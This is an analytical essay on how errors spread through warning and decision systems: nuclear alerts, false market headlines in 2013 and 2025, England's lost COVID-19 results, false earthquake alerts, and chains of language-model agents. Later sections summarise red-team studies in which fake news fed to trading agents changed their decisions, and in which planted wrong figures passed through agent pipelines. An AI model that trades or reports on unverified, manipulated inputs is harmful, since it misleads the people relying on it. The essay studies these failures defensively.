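Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war, more likely by misleading leaders than by launching a weapon itself. During a crisis, it could amplify leaders' mental blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation.

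This seems right as a judgement about probability. A government would have to choose to let software launch nuclear weapons, but misleading information could reach a president through systems introduced only to help. In the calculation above, software that wrongly convinced a leader that war was near would raise p from one in a million to one in 1,000, making the next false alarm five hundred times as believable even if sensors failed no more often than before.

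The argument still lacks direct evidence, because there is no public case in which AI misled a nuclear command. However, both researchers and officials have considered automatic launch. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat may be more convincing if nobody can withdraw it, but then nobody can stop the launch after a false alarm either. Soviet officials discussed a related idea in the 1980s. When tension was high, they would switch on a system that could order retaliation automatically if the leadership was dead, and they would tell the enemy they had done so. The proposal did not win enough support, and according to Podvig the Soviet system never operated in that mode.

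Warning data may also matter more to Russia now than it did to the Soviet Union. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data about a ballistic missile attack, and a 2024 revision added mass launches of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that this may be meant to keep opponents uncertain and doesn't prove that Russia prefers to launch on warning. The United States had a launch-under-attack option by 1979. The National Security Archive found in Odom's papers that he argued against relying on it that year because the warning systems were "just not good enough".

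### What states have promised about human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

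The American and Chinese statement covers only the decision, so a government could respect it even if software produced everything the leader knew about the attack. The 2022 pledge also covers the information that leads to the decision, but it doesn't specify what people must be able to see. In June 1980, people were in control at every command post, yet NORAD's staff could not see the false messages that their own equipment was sending. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) addresses this problem of making human control work in practice.

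Outsiders have little data for judging these systems. NORAD kept no record of false data transmissions before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought they happened two or three times a year. In 1985 GAO told Congress that false events "have not stopped". The conference counts from 1979 and 1980 are still among the few public figures on how often a nuclear warning system has reported a possible threat. No government appears to have published comparable figures, or any error rate, for AI in such a system.

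## False headlines and automated trading: 2013 and 2025

Officers who doubted a nuclear warning in 1979 could take a few minutes to compare it with other sensors, but a stock trader who takes that long may find that everyone else has already bought or sold. On 23 April 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House pushed American share prices down by about 1% in two minutes. On 7 April 2025, a false headline about a pause in US tariffs pushed them up by nearly 6% in ten minutes. Both moves reversed soon after people denied the reports. The news-reading programs of 2013 mostly scored individual words and were far simpler than today's language models. Nobody has publicly identified the programs that traded on the 2025 headline.

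### From a headline to a price

The decision chain begins when a news outlet or social media account publishes a headline, which software then classifies. In 2013, Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold services that tagged the words in a news article and rated each as good or bad news, according to Fortune's *Tweet retreat did high frequency reading crash the market* (2013). A trading program added up the ratings and sent orders to an exchange, and the orders moved the price.

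Other programs watch only prices and orders. Suppose one of them sells whenever a share falls by 0.3% within a minute. If a false headline makes other traders sell and the price drops by 0.4%, this program sells too. Its sales may push the price down far enough to trigger another program that sells after a 0.6% fall.

Both programs spread the error, although neither takes the headline as input. They respond to the price, which really did fall. The error concerns why it fell, which the price does not show, so comparing it with another exchange's price would only confirm the fall. Deleting the headline would not stop the programs either.

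### The hacked account in April 2013

At 1:07:50 p.m. in New York, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, traced the reaction on the Toronto exchange. A fund there that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.95% in just over two minutes. At 1:10:02 an AP reporter tweeted that hackers had taken over the account, and four seconds later a correspondent inside the White House also suggested a hack.

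The Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554 and had recovered by 1:18, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* (2013). The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013) reports that investors were already nervous because of the Boston Marathon bombing a week earlier.

The message also appeared on Bloomberg terminals, the data screens that banks and funds use. Bloomberg had added selected tweets to them less than three weeks earlier, according to The New York Times' *Twitter Speaks, Markets Listen and Fears Rise* (2013). Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange soon recognised the hoax because no television channel was reporting an explosion. This was a good independent check, since every channel would have covered a real attack on the White House within minutes.

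### The tariff headline of April 2025

The 2025 error began with a misread interview. A Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, whether President Donald Trump would consider a 90-day pause in the tariffs he had announced on 2 April. Hassett answered that "the president is going to decide what the president is going to decide". The timeline below draws on Czopek's *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied amid false headlines* (2025) and CNN's *How Actual 'Fake News' on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025).

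| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:30 | Hassett gives the interview |
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | "Hammer Capital", an X account with about 700 followers, posts that Hassett said Trump was considering a pause for all countries except China |
| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an X account with about 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, posts the same headline |
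| 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear |
| 10:15 | CNBC anchors read the headline on air, and a banner follows within a minute |
| 10:19 | Reuters sends an alert that cites CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports the White House's denial |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X calls the claim false |
| 12:28 | Reuters formally withdraws its alert |

The denial came 22 minutes after the first known post. The market had already gained about $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18, according to GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025). It lost more than $2.2 trillion of that gain by 10:40, according to The Journal's *How one tweet sent the US stock market on a $2.4 trillion rollercoaster*.

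Anyone who replayed the interview could have found the error. Instead, some people treated the rising price as evidence for the headline. Czopek, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the people behind Walter Bloomberg judged the headline credible "given the market movement". CNBC's anchors found it while looking for an explanation for the rally, and Reuters then relied on CNBC.

The rally was therefore a shared-source check, to the extent that traders were buying because of the same headline. Someone who saw the claim on X, CNBC and Reuters while prices rose could have counted four confirmations, though none was independent. One CNBC anchor said on air that his colleagues were still trying to trace the source, but this doubt did not appear in the banner.

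Nobody has established who wrote the headline. Hammer Capital said that "trading desks" were sending it out at 10:09, two minutes before its own post. NBC News reports that a screenshot of a supposed Goldman Sachs note with the same claim also circulated, but the bank found no evidence that it was authentic. Prices were already recovering from their early lows, so the first part of the climb may have been an ordinary rebound that the headline seemed to explain.

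### Why the 2025 market was so ready to react

Capelouto's *US stocks whipsaw on tariff uncertainty, social media rumors* (2025) reports that the S&P 500 had lost more than 10% of its value over four days and that morning briefly stood 20% below its recent peak. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes the market's reaction to the false report as a sign of how desperate people were for relief from the tariffs.

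The tariffs had made the stakes unusually high, so an unsourced headline could move the whole market even if investors trusted it only modestly. Suppose a pause in the tariffs would raise share prices by 10%, and investors put its probability at 10% before the headline and 70% after it. Prices should then rise by about 5.9% (1.07 ÷ 1.01). If a pause would raise share prices by only 1%, the same change in belief would raise them by about 0.6%.

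The claim was also plausible. A careful reader on Monday could have doubted the headline's source but had little reason to rule out a pause. On 9 April, two days after the White House called the claim fake news, Trump announced a 90-day pause in some tariffs for every country except China.

### How much of each move came from software

Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought that people made the first trades after the 2013 tweet and that programs then followed the falling price. He told Fortune that high-speed trading firms did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most of their programs respond to data within milliseconds. He also said that 20% of the market's trading volume had disappeared in 20 seconds, which suggested to him that many programs were behaving alike.

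Other experts disagreed. Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading told Dawn that computers may have sold because of the tweet itself. Adam Sussman of the research firm Tabb Group thought people had played a minor role, because professionals would have looked for a second source before selling. But Rich Brown, whose unit at Thomson Reuters sold machine-readable news, told The New York Times he had no doubt that people had reacted too, although electronic trading had made the problem worse.

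Hunsader's account seems the most convincing because it is based on a measured delay, while the others are based on how traders usually behave. But a slower program that read the tweet could also have produced the 15-second gap, and no public data separates sales by people from sales by software.

Even less is known about 2025. NBC News reports that many investors use software that searches headlines for signals to buy or sell, but it doesn't estimate what share of the trades that software made. The cheering at the exchange and the remarks on CNBC show that people believed the headline, but they don't show how much those people bought.

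### Trading halts and price limits

A trading halt, often called a circuit breaker, stops all trading for a time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in *Stock market circuit breakers* that a market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
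| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

The 2013 fall was far smaller than these thresholds. The Dow had been up by about 1% that day, so even at its lowest it was roughly where it had closed the day before. In 2025 the false headline raised prices, and market-wide halts apply only to falls. The drop after the denial did not trigger a halt because it mostly cancelled the earlier rise.

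Another safeguard, called Limit Up-Limit Down, limits both rises and falls in individual shares. For large companies, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the price must stay within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A steady rise of 6% over ten minutes would not trigger a pause, because the average rises too and the price is never more than about 1.5% above it. Exchanges may still have paused some shares that jumped faster.

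Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later, have limits that bar trades beyond a certain price. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) lists downward limits of 7%, 13% and 20% for some stock index futures. In March 2020 their overnight limit was 5% in either direction, but the tariff headline appeared during the day.

A halt also helps only if it lasts until the false report is corrected. In 2013, a five-minute pause would have given the AP time to do that. In 2025, even if the rules had allowed a 15-minute halt at 10:15, it would have ended three minutes before the denial.

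### Who lost money when prices recovered

Unlike the strike on the school in Minab, the false headlines of 2013 and 2025 did no lasting harm to most of the people they affected. The 2013 hoax briefly erased $136 billion and the 2025 headline briefly added $2.4 trillion, but these were changes in the estimated value of all shares, most of which nobody sold.

People who traded at the wrong moment lost money. Someone who bought $10,000 of shares after a 6% rise, then sold them when the price had fallen back to its level before the rise, would have lost about $570. Risk Management Magazine's *Too Fast for the Market* (2013) describes how sudden crashes hurt investors with stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once it falls to a chosen price. These orders are meant to limit losses, but if the price rebounds within minutes, the investor has already sold at a low price and misses the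 recovery.

Slower dealers were also at a disadvantage in 2013. Dealers post standing offers to buy and sell. Baldauf and Mollner found that faster dealers were better at cancelling outdated offers before others could exploit them, which left slower dealers buying at the old, higher prices. Baldauf and Mollner valued these trades using prices at 1:10:00, just before the correction, so a slow dealer who kept the shares may have recovered the loss.

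Some people profited. The person behind Hammer Capital said publicly that they had traded on the 2025 swing, according to NBC News. In 2013, the US futures regulator examined 28 types of contract for suspicious trades around the time of the tweet.

### Trading agents built on language models

A program that counts words can't judge whether a report is plausible, but a language model might be able to. Wang and Saxena tested three current models by giving each 300 shares and showing it the 2013 tweet, with "the President" in place of Obama's name. The DeepSeek model decided to sell in 99% of cases and Google's Gemini in 96%. OpenAI's model almost always held the shares, and most of its answers called for confirmation.

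When the tweet included Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It had probably learned about the incident in training, which would not help it with a new hoax. OpenAI's model was not always cautious either, and sold in 77% of cases after an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company.

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents followed the models' measured behaviour. The fake SEC headline lowered the price by 0.1% without agents, but with 400 agents the market fell by at least 5% in every run.

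Another simulation isolated the reaction to prices by replacing the headline with a large sale that lowered the price by 9.2%. When 400 agents behaved like the DeepSeek model, which tended to sell after large falls if it was already losing money, the drop grew to 17.3%. Agents modelled on OpenAI's system did not trade on price changes alone, so they did not deepen the drop.

The simulated Limit Up-Limit Down rule did not pause trading in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline, because the five-minute average fell along with the price. A rule that froze new orders after a sharp fall, without consulting the language model, limited the average drop to 1.1%. Requiring a second source prevented the headline crash but did not stop sales made in response to price movements. Stop-loss orders made matters much worse, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

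These crashes depended on timing. Each agent made a decision every four minutes and sold everything in one order. When the agents' intervals varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 still caused one in 97%.

In another paper, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), Wang and Saxena fed false reports to a trading agent in about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. The fabricated news changed the decision 62% of the time on average, counting changes in the number of shares as well as switches between buying and selling. For some reports, removing a sign of credibility such as a named source cut the rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. The agent apparently judged these reports by how they looked. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, but the newer GPT-5 was no better at resisting false factual claims.

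Other experiments found smaller effects. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a test called AutoRedTrader in which 69% of fake items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. *TradeTrap* (2025) tested two agents with fake news. The one that chose its own steps overreacted, and its returns never fully recovered. The one that followed a fixed sequence of steps was still influenced by the fake news, but the sequence kept it from taking extreme positions.

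## Lost COVID-19 test results and false earthquake alerts

Traders soon found out that the headlines of 2013 and 2025 were false. A lost report of a real event can be harder to notice, because later stages of the decision chain receive nothing they could question. In autumn 2020, nearly 16,000 positive COVID-19 tests went missing from England's case figures and contact-tracing system, and officials took about a week to notice. Earthquake alerts in Japan in January 2018 and in the United States in December 2025 warned of strong earthquakes that did not happen, and people knew this within minutes. All these systems followed fixed rules, and none used AI in today's sense.

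### How a spreadsheet limit hid a growing epidemic

Laboratories sent positive results to Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency. An automated process used Excel files to load them into PHE's central system, which supplied data for the official case counts and to the contact tracers. BBC News' *Excel* (2020) reports that PHE's developers had chosen XLS, an old file format that holds about 65,000 rows. Newer Excel files hold more than a million. Each test result created several rows, so one XLS file could hold about 1,400 cases.

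Accounts of the fault differ. Fetzer and Graeber (2020) write in *Does Contact Tracing Work?* that the process cut off all rows beyond the limit. Dido Harding, who ran the tracing service, denied that the old format was to blame. In a letter to MPs published by UK Parliament, she wrote that the process had not uploaded some files because they exceeded a size threshold. The difference matters for finding the fault, because a simple count of files would reveal a missing file but not a shortened one, which still arrives and looks complete.

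On either account, the limit did no harm while cases were few but removed more of them as the epidemic grew. In the week before the discovery, England reported an average of 4,853 new cases a day. After officials added the backlog, the average for the following week was 11,814. According to Times & Star, the government's dashboard showed 6,968 new cases on 2 October and omitted another 4,786. About 41% of that day's total was therefore missing.

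Public Health England (PHE) found the problem overnight on 2 October. *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) puts the loss at 15,841 cases that should have appeared between 25 September and 2 October, three quarters of them in the last three days. People who tested positive still received their results as usual, with instructions to isolate, so for a week the health service was telling far more people that they were infected than it was counting as cases. Comparing those two numbers would probably have exposed the fault.

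### Decisions based on the incomplete figures

The loss affected contact tracing most directly. Tracers ask infected people who they have met, then advise those contacts to isolate. An estimated 48,000 contacts did not get that advice in time.

The missing cases were also left out of the dashboards that officials used to follow the epidemic. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* that this had not affected the basis for the previous week's decisions on local restrictions. His reason, quoted in City A.M.'s *Matt Hancock*, was that the missing cases were "essentially evenly spread" and had changed the level of the epidemic but not its shape.

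If every area had lost the same share of its results, the ranking of areas would not have changed, and the government might well have chosen the same places for restrictions. But the epidemic would have looked smaller and slower everywhere, which matters when deciding how strict the restrictions should be. Manchester had 495.6 new cases per 100,000 people in the week to 1 October, up from 223.2 the week before, according to corrected figures reported by The Independent.

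Correcting the error then overloaded the contact tracers. Haroona Irshad-Franklin, who led the tracing operation at the time, told the UK's COVID-19 inquiry that the monitoring system had missed the lost cases (*Witness Statement of Haroona Irshad-Franklin*, 2025). Her team could not prepare because nobody consulted it before releasing the backlog. She brought in 6,500 extra hours of work that weekend.

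She recalled that dealing with about 80% of the cases took about 48 hours, and that the rest had become too old to trace. Figures from the time suggest slower progress. Hancock reported 51% by Monday morning, and Harding reported 79% on 12 October. Tracing also slowed for other people. Of the contacts whom tracers reached, the share reached within 24 hours fell from over 80% to just above 60% and did not recover until late October.

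### Fetzer and Graeber's natural experiment

The economists Fetzer and Graeber treated the error as a natural experiment, because it seemed to have delayed tracing more in some areas than in others by chance. PHE had not published where the missing cases were, so they inferred this from old copies of the public data. Normally, about 95% of positive tests appeared in the figures within five days, so for each of 315 districts they compared the number of positive tests from 20 to 27 September that were public on 2 October with the final number in November. The differences added up to 7,242 late cases.

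They then compared how infections changed from before the error to after it in districts with many late cases and districts with few. Districts where the epidemic was already growing faster could have distorted the result, so in one version they compared only pairs of districts with similar epidemics. One pair was Adur, with 6.3 late cases per 100,000 people, and Watford, with 3.44.

In the main calculation, each late case was associated with about 25 additional infections over six weeks. Across several versions of the calculation, the total ranged from 126,836 to 185,188 infections and from 1,521 to 2,049 deaths. The lower figures would be 22.5% of all infections and 30.6% of all COVID-19 deaths recorded in that period. According to the abstract of the 2021 journal version, reproduced in Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary*, properly traced cases were associated with 63% fewer later infections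 than the late ones.

Fetzer and Graeber also repeated the calculation with reporting delays from dates unaffected by the fault. Those delays did not predict later growth, which supports the method. But Johns Hopkins' *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a review of the study, points out that nobody has explained why some areas lost more cases than others. If the reason also affected how fast the virus spread, the comparison would overstate the spreadsheet's effect. The review also questions the size of the effect, because each infected person had only about three contacts outside the home. Fetzer and Graeber themselves advise against taking the totals at face value.

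### Why delay costs more while an epidemic is growing

Three contacts can still lead to 25 infections, because the people they infect can infect others. If the virus passes to new people every five days, there are about eight rounds of infection in six weeks. The table shows the total number of infections that result from one additional infection, including that first one.

| New infections caused by each case | Total infections after eight rounds |
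|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 8 |
| 1.3 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 49 |

A missed phone call therefore leads to six times as many infections when each case infects 1.3 others as when each infects 0.8. This made the spreadsheet limit especially harmful, because it removed cases only when there were many of them.

By this arithmetic, Fetzer and Graeber's result holds only if each late case caused about one additional infection at the start. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) later looked for those infections directly. In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes*, they followed 15,285 of the late cases and compared them with 43,742 unaffected cases from the same days. The median time from test to tracing was six days in the late group and three in the other.

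The delay made little difference to most outcomes. Among contacts outside the home, 6.3% became infected in the late group and 5.7% in the other group. Among the contacts of those newly infected people, the shares were 7.9% and 5.9%. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly. Applied to the number of contacts in the late group, these differences amount to about 90 additional infections. Even if each of those had led to 24 infections, the total would be about 2,100, far below 125,000.

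This comparison probably misses some of the harm. It includes only contacts whom people reported, and if the backlog slowed tracing for everyone, it also harmed the comparison group. Several members of the team worked for PHE's successor agency, but they had more direct data than Fetzer and Graeber because they knew which cases had been late. The true number of infections was probably well below 125,000, but there isn't enough evidence to give a precise figure. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a 2025 review, rates the overall British evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive.

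### How sensor readings become an earthquake alert

An earthquake sends out fast primary waves and slower, more destructive secondary waves. As *The Quake That Wasn't* explains, the Japan Meteorological Agency sends alerts when its sensors detect primary waves, ideally before the secondary waves reach people.

A passing lorry can trigger a single sensor, so warning software looks for several readings that fit one earthquake at one place and time. It then estimates the magnitude from the strength of the shaking and the sensors' distance from the source. The same shaking implies a larger earthquake if the source is further away, so matching a sensor to the wrong earthquake can also make the magnitude estimate wrong.

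That probably happened in Japan on 5 January 2018. At 11:02 a.m. a magnitude 4.4 earthquake struck off Ibaraki, northeast of Tokyo, and at almost the same time a magnitude 3.9 earthquake struck Toyama, about 350 kilometres away. According to the agency's statement, reported by The Japan Times (2018), the system processed the two as one event. It estimated a magnitude of 6.4, which means about 100 times the ground motion of the larger earthquake. If the shaking in Toyama had come from Ibaraki, it would have pointed to a powerful earthquake.

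Free Malaysia Today's *Two minor quakes ‘wrongly trigger’ Japan’s alert system* (2018) reports that millions of people in and around Tokyo received the alert. The sensors had detected real earthquakes, and the error arose when the software combined their readings. China Daily describes a network of about 1,000 observation points and a control room staffed around the clock by at least seven officers, but the officers can't review an alert that has to go out within seconds.

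### The earthquake that did not happen in Nevada

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates for the West Coast, announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. It sent the first message just after 8:07 a.m. local time (ShakeAlert, 2025). People in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away, received the alert, and the USGS cancelled it several minutes later, according to *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada were a false alarm* (Fang, 2025).

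According to the preliminary explanation in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the software misinterpreted data from five seismometers as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data centres. The fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were not sufficient.

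Three of the five sensors shared a fault, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed. To use invented numbers, suppose each sensor gives a false reading in one minute out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, all five sensors will be wrong in the same minute about once in 1.9 billion years. If an equally common communications fault affects three sensors at once, all five will be wrong whenever that fault coincides with errors in the other two, about once in 1,900 years. A shared fault can therefore make a safeguard a million times weaker than its designers expect.

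As with nuclear warnings, waiting for more sensors uses up the time to respond. On 9 December 2024, a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 63 kilometres east of Carson City. ShakeAlert (2024) estimated the magnitude correctly in its first message, 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began. If secondary waves travel at 3.5 kilometres per second, they reached Carson City after about 18 seconds, giving the city at most two seconds of warning. Another ten seconds of checking would have left everyone within about 92 kilometres without warning.

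### When to act on an unchecked warning

If there is no time for a check, acting makes sense when

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the chance that the warning is real. As with nuclear alarms, it depends partly on how likely the danger was beforehand. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest value of p that justifies action: the harm a false alarm causes, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm that acting on a real warning prevents.

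Suppose that slowing a train when an earthquake alert arrives avoids $20 million of harm if the earthquake is real and costs $20,000 in delays if it isn't. The driver can speed up again a few minutes later. The train should slow down if the chance of a real earthquake is above about 0.1%. At a 1% chance, the expected benefit is $200,000 and the expected cost is $19,800, so the alerts would be worth obeying even if most of them were false.

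An irreversible action can require a much higher probability that the threat is real. Suppose a ship's crew can shoot down an approaching aircraft. Firing saves 40 sailors if the aircraft is an attacker and kills 290 passengers if it is an airliner. If each life counts equally, the crew should fire only if the probability of an attacker is above about 88%. At 70%, firing would save 28 sailors and kill 87 passengers on average.

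The formula compares acting now with not acting, so it can give the wrong answer when a check is still possible. When p is 95%, the result favors firing, because the 38 expected lives saved outweigh the 14.5 lost. But suppose that waiting one minute would reveal what the aircraft is, with a 10% risk that an attacker strikes first. Waiting would then lose 3.8 lives on average and save 14.5, so the crew should wait.

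The rule also works only when there is a warning, so it could not have helped England's contact tracers. Phoning a contact takes little effort, so the tracers would have had good reason to act even on doubtful records, but they did not know that any records were missing.

### False alerts and public trust

A false alert can also do harm later if people ignore the next one. Six days after the Nevada alert, members of Congress wrote to the director of the USGS. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), they acknowledged that the agency removed the alert quickly, but they described confusion "among emergency managers and the public" and questioned the criteria for sending alerts. The letter is evidence of public concern, but it doesn't measure whether people became less willing to take cover. Lost data can damage confidence too, and Irshad-Franklin called the late release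 of the English cases "operationally and reputationally damaging".

Even a small loss of trust could matter because so many people receive these alerts. If a false alert lowers the share of people who take cover from 60% to 57%, then among one million people who get an alert, 30,000 fewer will protect themselves in the next real earthquake. That loss belongs in the formula as part of the harm from a false alarm, and it raises the probability required before sending an alert to the public.

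Unlike people, automatic train brakes respond to the hundredth alert just as they did to the first. An operator could therefore send an uncertain warning to trains immediately and wait for one more sensor before sending it to phones. In a real earthquake, that delay would most affect the people closest to it, because they have the fewest seconds to spare.

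## Experiments with chains of language-model agents

Researchers can run a chain of AI agents hundreds of times, plant an error at a chosen stage and compare the results with those of the same chain without the error. They can't do this with a real event, such as rerunning the Nevada earthquake alert with one sensor repaired. Two such experiments from 2026 measured how often a wrong figure survives and what helps later stages recover from it. Both used models much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so their percentages may not apply to current systems.

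### How agents hand over their work

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a task, instructions and often tools such as web search. Singh and Pawar tested a chain of four agents. A Researcher copies figures from a company's financial filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks the report for consistency. All four use the same model with different instructions.

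The agents pass plain text along the chain. The Analyst receives the Researcher's figures but not the filing, and the text doesn't indicate how certain each figure is. The Reviewer has no access to the filing either.

In a hypothetical example from Singh and Pawar, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%, the Writer blames the rise on supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the report because it is consistent. With the true figure and the same previous year, costs would have fallen by about 4%. Anyone with the filing could have corrected the Researcher's figure in seconds, but correcting the final report also means removing the explanation for a rise that never happened.

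### Planting 346 wrong figures

Singh and Pawar used 140 questions about real company filings, with answers supplied by experts. After the Researcher finished, a program changed two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The other agents then worked as usual.

Two checkers examined the text after each stage. The language model GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to any source, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

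| Text examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by comparison with reference values | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Report after review | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of GPT-4o's decline occurred at the first handover, where the figures became growth rates and ratios. In the final text, 82 of the planted errors (23.7%) got past both checkers.

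Some of this decline may be harmless, because a checker can't find a wrong figure that a later agent has left out. In a second chain, run on Gemini 2.5 Flash without any checks, only 60.7% of the planted figures reached the final report. Singh and Pawar count the 82 errors as surviving undetected, but some had probably dropped out of the text.

They also gave the Researcher's altered figures to four other models. The weakest, Llama 3 70B, found 51.4% of the errors, and the strongest, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0%. Qwen found 98.0% of the altered percentages but only 85.6% of the altered dollar amounts, probably because adding ten points to a growth rate can make it absurd, while a cost that is 13% too high still looks normal for a large company. A stronger model may have memorised more companies' accounts, but it can't recognise a plausible error in a figure it hasn't memorised and can't look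 up.

Singh and Pawar estimate that the Qwen model's detection rate would fall to between 60% and 65% by the final report. They projected this from the decline they measured with other checkers and did not test the Qwen model at the later stages.

### Checks at each handover and at the end

The Gemini chain ran in three versions. The first had no checks, the second compared the numbers in the final report with reference values, and the third made the same comparison at each of the three handovers and added a correction for the next agent.

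| Share of planted figures still present | No checks | Check at every handover |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst's calculations | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer's report | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Final report | 60.7% | 16.2% |

With only the end check, 58.4% survived. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But no agent came after the end check, so it could detect a wrong figure but not correct it, and the survival rate was bound to be close to the 60.7% without checks. The experiment shows that a check must be able to change the result, but it doesn't show that late checks are useless. A fairer test would have let the end check send the report back to the Writer.

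Singh and Pawar take the last of their three escape rates (24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%) as evidence that an error is almost impossible to remove once it is part of a narrative. However, each rate is a share of all 346 planted figures, including those that earlier checks had already removed. Only about a quarter of the figures were still in the text when the third check ran, and it flagged 10.7% of the original total, or a little over two fifths of what was left. The three checks missed about 22%, 26% and 57% of the wrong figures that reached them. Late errors were harder to catch, but the 89.3% rate greatly overstates the share that got past the last check.

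These rates predict 10.6% survival, but the measured figure was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to changes in format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which the comparison did not always recognise. All three checks used the same comparison, so a number in an unfamiliar format could get past all of them. The first check flagged 75.4% of the planted figures and all three together flagged 76.9%, so the later checks mostly flagged figures that the first had already found.

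Flagging a figure twice may still have helped. The Analyst often repeated wrong figures despite the first correction, and the largest drop in errors came after the second check. Singh and Pawar recommend prioritizing the first check over the others, but they did not test it alone. Judging by the shares in the table, the first check alone would probably have removed far fewer errors than all three together.

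The checks raised the share of reports without any planted error from 18.6% to 68.6%, and only one of their 266 interventions flagged a correct value. In 87 cases, though, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without inserting the right one. An evaluator scored these reports 3.93 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 4.44 for reports from the chain with the end check. The evaluator was not given the true figures, so it could score a fluent report with a wrong figure higher than an accurate one with a missing figure.

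The 16.2% is probably optimistic for ordinary use, because few working chains have reference values for the answers they are meant to find. In the crystal database built by Manoj and colleagues, where the errors arose naturally, the checks held back or rejected 402 of 816 values, but 30 of the 112 accepted values that the team audited were still defective. Simple rules, mainly about crystal symmetry, caught 21 of those 30 without needing reference values.

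### Giving later stages the original problem

Bu and colleagues examined what a chain needs to recover from an error. Their chain had four stages, which extracted the facts from an arithmetic word problem, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. They ran 120 problems through the chain. In the faulty runs, a program added a false step and a wrong answer to the first stage's output for every problem. Bu and colleagues varied how many of the three later stages had a return to the source, meaning that they could read the original problem as well as the previous stage's output.

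The experiments measured each chain's retained accuracy, which is its accuracy with the fault divided by its accuracy without it. The main model, Qwen3-14B, solved 56.7% of the problems without the fault and 20.8% with it. When all the later stages could read the problem, the model solved 86.7% without the fault and 60.0% with it.

| Model | Accuracy retained, previous output only | Accuracy retained, original problem too |
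|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Phi-4 | 23.0% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 95.7% |

Llama's high percentages are misleading. Its chain solved only 20% of the problems even without the planted error, and adding the error did not lower that share by a statistically detectable amount.

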